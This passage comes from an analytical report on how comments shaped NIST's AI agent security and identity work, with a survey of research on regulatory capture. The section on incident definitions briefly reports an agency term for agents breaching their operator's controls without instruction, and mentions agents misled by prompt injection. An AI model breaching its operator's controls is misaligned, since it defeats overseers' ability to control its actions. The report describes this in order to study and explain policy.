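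The danger will be greater when NIST moves from principles to working examples. Its project *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* is to produce a practice guide and demonstrations, which have to run on real software. The NIST paper that opened the project, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), says that naming a product does not mean recommending it, but a cautious buyer may still choose the product that NIST used. Demonstrating at least two different designs, one of them cheap enough for a small firm, would reduce this danger more than the disclaimer does.

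### What the comments could not have caused

NIST had begun much of its work on agents before the comment period ended. The table lists its main steps and shows whether replies to the RFI could have prompted them.

| NIST's step | Date | Possible effect of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for AI overlays to SP 800-53 | 2025 | None |
| Concept paper on agent identity | 5 February 2026 | None on the letters that arrived in March |
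| AI Agent Standards Initiative | By 18 February 2026 | None on the letters that arrived in March |
| Summary of the responses | May 2026 | Direct, since the replies are its subject |
| Practices for AI incidents | 16 October 2026 | Possible on the definition of an incident |
| Ten principles for agent identity | 27 October 2026 | Possible, but another consultation is the likelier source |
| New draft of the attack taxonomy | 9 November 2026 | Possible on the details |

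CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to promote secure agents that can work with each other. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three strands: industry-led standards, open-source protocols maintained by their users, and research on agent security and identity. Several of these resemble what companies asked for. But ANSI reported the launch 19 days before the deadline, and the letters from TechNet (2026), the Frontier Model Forum and the Princeton researchers are all dated 9 March. These letters can't have caused the programme, though they could still affect it.

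CAISI staff may have read a few early comments by then, and companies could have made the same requests in meetings. Even so, the timing shows that NIST had chosen industry-led standards and made identity a priority before it received most of the evidence it had asked for, so it was consulting more on how to do the work than on whether to do it.

In May 2026 NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It found wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new threats, that security concerns are holding back their adoption, and that established security principles still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to explain how to put guidance into practice, help organisations share information, and promote standards. Publishing the summary makes the process more transparent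 but does not commit NIST to any of these requests.

### The incident definition and the identity principles

Of the companies' requests, the one from Anthropic and Microsoft most closely matches what US agencies have published so far. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduced the term "SI control incident" for cases where an agent breaches its operator's controls without being instructed to. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this differs from the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the source of the incident, rather than a computer system being its target.

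That only partly addresses the gap the two companies had described. The agencies left out cases in which an outsider tricks an agent through prompt injection, because they count those actions as instructed. The new term also does not change the federal law the companies had criticised, which only Congress can change.

The definition could have come from sources other than the comments. The White House had told NIST in July 2025 to bring AI into its guidance on incident response, so the comments did not cause the project. NIST also held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 and took feedback from its consortium, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST (2026) listed the head of Amazon Web Services' customer incident response team as a workshop speaker, with a talk on defending AI models. Companies could therefore influence the text through at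 least the docket, the workshop and the consortium, and only the docket left a full public record. The wording matches a change the comments asked for, and it is plausible that they influenced it.

The ten identity principles also resemble requests in the docket. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST wants each agent to have its own accountable identity, minimal access that the operator can revoke, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST also wants people to intervene in higher-stakes situations. It wrote that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which is close to Amazon's argument for controls outside the model.

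But the credit probably belongs to the separate consultation on identity, which *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) opened in February. It drew more than 600 responses, which Biometric Update reports directly shaped the principles. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the principles. A company could have sent the same advice to both, so the RFI may have reinforced a point without being its source.

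The principles describe what an identity system should achieve and leave the choice of design open, as the bankers and TechNet had wanted. Organisations can also apply them according to risk, which gives small developers some flexibility. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), the November draft of NIST's attack taxonomy, updates one of the six texts that CAISI listed in the RFI. Hamin also co-wrote the summary of responses, so he or she knew what commenters had said about new threats. The draft fits the request to extend existing guidance, but NIST had issued the previous edition in March 2025 and might have updated the taxonomy anyway.

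## What research finds about whose comments change official texts

Political scientists have studied public comments for decades, mostly those on binding federal rules. Their samples are much larger than six pieces of NIST work, so they can look for patterns that would not show up in a single document.

### Business comments on binding rules

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined nearly 1,700 comments on 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They recorded who sent each comment and whether the sender wanted more or less regulation, then checked whether the final rule regulated more or less than the draft. Business interests sent more than 57% of the comments and public interest groups 6%, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Final rules tended to change in the direction businesses wanted, especially when more businesses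 commented. The Yackees found no such effect for other commenters.

The Yackees' study is well known, but 30 rules is a small sample. Public interest groups sent only about 100 of the comments, or about three per rule, so the study could easily have missed some of their influence. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research had found little evidence that industry had disproportionate influence.

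Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence but attention from the president did not. According to the Niskanen Center, another think tank, Maraam Dwidar of the University of Texas found that agencies change their rules more for coalitions of different kinds of organisations. A plausible reason is that an agency learns more when a trade association and a consumer group agree than when two trade associations do.

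### Small requests and polite replies

Agencies grant modest requests more readily than ambitious ones. Stuart Shapiro's Mercatus Center paper, *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. They made changes on over half of the issues where commenters only wanted clearer language, and on a significantly lower share where commenters wanted a different policy. Agencies answered objections to a rule's legal basis in detail but rarely changed the policy because of them. Similarly, ITI got a sentence on measurement into the AI risk framework but not the fifth function it requested.

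An agency's reply to a comment is weak evidence that the comment influenced the rule. Love (2026), whose work Tran and colleagues summarise, analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to build a record that will stand up in court.

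This complicates a more hopeful result in Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026). Kinnard studied letters from members of Congress to the Securities and Exchange Commission about its proposed rules, and found that the commission responded more to high-quality letters than to letters from powerful members. But Kinnard measured responses by citations in the final rules, so a high-quality letter may have received an answer without changing the rule. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

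### Influence before the draft

Some of the most useful lobbying happens before there is a draft to comment on. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, and co-authors studied the EPA's rules on toxic air pollution from more than 100 industries. Industry sent 81% of the comments and public interest groups sent 4%. Business outnumbered public interest groups by even more in direct contacts with the agency, by at least 20 to 1, according to Remapping Debate's *Regulators don't listen to us*.

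Wagner warned against concluding that business was making all the decisions. Public interest groups may not have tried as hard as businesses did, and an agency that expects industry to sue may talk to companies mainly to protect its rule.

Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee studied a later stage, when a White House office reviews agencies' rules. They used software to measure how much each text changed during the review and compared the changes with records of lobbyists' meetings. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that more lobbying was associated with more substantive change, and that the process tended to favour business. The centre campaigns for stronger regulation, so it has an interest in this finding. Meeting records matter for this kind of research because without them, a researcher could see that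 a text had changed but could not connect the change to a visitor.

### Why NIST may be different

Agencies must respond to significant comments only when they make binding rules. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, explains that courts long treated this duty as part of judging whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described it as procedural about a decade ago. Without such replies from NIST, researchers do not have the kind of written reasons that Love could analyse.

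The threat of a lawsuit is also much weaker for NIST texts than for binding rules. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research suggesting that organised groups send agencies huge comments to prepare for later litigation, a tactic known as "packing the record". A company has little reason to do this with a NIST text that carries no penalties. Some of business's influence over binding rules may come from agencies' fear of losing in court, and businesses would not have that influence over NIST.

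Companies could also have more influence at NIST than at the EPA, which can fine a factory that breaks its rules. NIST's guidance has no effect if companies refuse to use it, so its staff have a good reason to write something companies will accept, even if nobody lobbies them. Researchers also cannot always code a change to a NIST text as "more" or "less" regulation. A change from "should" to "may" is easy to classify, but a new appendix on testing could help companies, burden them or do both.

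The mix of commenters differs too. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 326 comments on the 2024 inquiry into open AI models by NTIA, NIST's sister agency. Individuals sent 74% of them, firms 9% and trade associations 3%. Aaronson and Moreno judged that officials had not been responsive, because they didn't show people what became of their comments. Many anonymous commenters had argued strongly for open models, and they got roughly what they wanted when NTIA decided against restricting the models at the time, but they may not have known whether anyone had read their comments.

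### Private standards bodies

Like private standards organisations, NIST writes technical texts that nobody has to follow at first. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli studied three such private organisations: the International Accounting Standards Board, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The last two together produce 85% of international product standards.

These bodies keep few records, so Büthe and Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms in several countries and carried out over 200 interviews. They found that standard-setting is highly political, although participants argue in technical language. A country's influence depended on whether its companies and other interested groups learned about a proposed standard early and then presented a common position. Economic power did not determine how much influence a country had.

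*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) argues that American interests tend to prevail in accounting rules and European interests in product rules, because American institutions are well organised in finance but poorly organised in product standards, where European ones are better.

The United States has been weaker in the kind of standard-setting that ISO does, which includes its AI standards. NIST's zero drafts could help by giving Americans an early text to unite behind. They would also make commenting to NIST matter more, because a company that shaped the American position would also have influence abroad. But Büthe and Mattli mainly explain why some countries do better than others. Their findings do not show which companies or groups prevail within a country, and they predate the current work on AI standards.

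### What AI commenters send

Tran and colleagues have made the largest comparison of comments on federal AI policy so far. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 dockets at ten agencies and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, mass campaigns and unusable files. Businesses sent 709 of those, more than any other group. The researchers used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked samples by hand.

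The researchers tested for "information capture", in which companies gain control by sending regulators more technical material than anyone else can match. The results did not fit this pattern. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with more than nine for one from a university or civil society group. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual companies, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to their associations.

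Citations are an imperfect measure of information, because a developer can describe its own tests in detail without citing anything, and it may be the only one with that knowledge. Tran and colleagues also didn't measure what agencies did with the evidence, so they can't say whether better-sourced comments had more effect.

Their data probably include the submissions on the 2025 AI Action Plan, because they downloaded comments in bulk from the federal research office that published those submissions. Also, in one of their examples of a mass campaign, an artist and a small business owner object in nearly the same words to "special carve outs" from copyright law for AI companies. If the data include the whole docket, at least two thirds of its more than 10,000 submissions were too short to keep. Removing them is reasonable in a study of evidence, and other research has found that mass comments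 have little measurable effect on final rules. But if that many were removed, the total of 10,000 is a poor guide to how many detailed arguments the White House received.

### What counts as capture

People who worry about industry's role in AI policy often speak of "regulatory capture", but they mean different things by it. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined it broadly as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). By that definition, any successful comment from a company would count as capture, including one that corrected an error.

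*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition of capture that is more helpful here. Industry influence must have caused a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. The definition excludes bad policies that officials wrote without industry's help and good policies that companies asked for.

The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, who named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but some experts also wanted innovation or legal certainty, which can conflict with preventing harm.

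Most of the experts were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about large companies seeking strict rules to keep out competitors. Many people associate capture with the second problem, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971. Only three of the experts discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, a danger that Wallsten and Oh Lam later raised about standards for agents.

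### Seventeen interviews on channels of influence

Wei and colleagues held the interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to people in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. The table gives some of the results.

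| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety policy as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding for university labs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Claims that only people who build AI understand it |
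| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund sympathetic candidates |
| Information overload | 1 | The many industry comments on NIST's AI risk framework |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Possible delaying tactics in AI standards bodies |

The numbers show how many interviews covered each channel, not how well it works. The sample was small and not random, and the list may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence industry had.

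The single example of information overload is not very convincing, because an agency can manage 400 sets of comments over 18 months, even if they are a lot of reading. Agenda-setting is a more serious possibility. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind influenced NIST's misuse guidelines before anyone could comment on them, because the first draft drew on their safety policies.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues examined 100 news articles and identified 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of regulatory capture. Attempts to shape the public story about AI were among the most common, often by arguing that regulation stifles innovation. News articles are a reasonable source for what companies say and do in public, but they can't show that a particular sentence in an official text changed as a result.

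### Telling expertise from capture

Companies have information about their models that NIST needs, and they also have money at stake. A single request can reflect both, so a company's motive doesn't reliably show whether its advice is good.

A more useful test is whether people with no stake in the outcome can check the reason for a change. OpenAI's advice to use control groups easily passes this test, because any statistician can check the reasoning. A claim that disclosing some detail would help attackers is harder to check if only the company knows the detail. NIST could ask an independent expert to review the detail in confidence before agreeing to leave it out.

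Advice also deserves more trust when following it would burden the adviser. For example, Anthropic proposed that the government might eventually require developers to run safety tests, a requirement that would apply to Anthropic too. This is an imperfect guide, since a rich company may welcome a cost that would ruin a smaller rival.

The best evidence of whether industry's comments improved a standard or captured it would come after publication. NIST's 2026 draft on documentation, for example, lets developers leave out most information about a model. If buyers later suffer losses because a developer left out a known weakness, and NIST had made that field optional at industry's request, the case for capture would be fairly strong. If the shorter template leads hundreds of developers to publish something useful for the first time, industry's advice will have improved the standard. Nobody can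 know yet, because NIST has not finished the text.

### What drafts and comments can't show

Researchers who carefully compare drafts with comments can still misjudge who caused a change. Focusing on requests that other commenters opposed helps, but leaves far fewer cases to study.

Private contact can also hide the real cause of a change. If a company persuades NIST's staff at a meeting in March and a university makes the same point in a letter in May, researchers who read the public file will credit the university. The company might not submit a written comment at all. And if staff leave a proposal out of a draft because they expect companies to object, researchers will have no comment or change to find.

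Commenters also choose what to ask for. *Policy Influence*, by the political scientist Devin Judge-Lord, measures success by whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted, but groups may be more likely to mobilise when they already expect to win. Suppose an association requests ten changes and gets only the eight that NIST's staff had already planned and mentioned at a workshop. A small charity requests the ten changes it considers most important and gets two, neither of which NIST had planned. The association's success rate is 80% and the charity's is 20%, even though only the charity's requests changed the text.

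Large computer-based studies do not solve these problems. Tran and colleagues report that these studies have found at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain. That could mean that comments rarely matter, or that software is bad at recognising when a rule has met a request. Before opening the comments, NIST staff could list the changes they already plan to make, then publish that list with the next draft. This would take little work and provide much better evidence of whether comments change the text.
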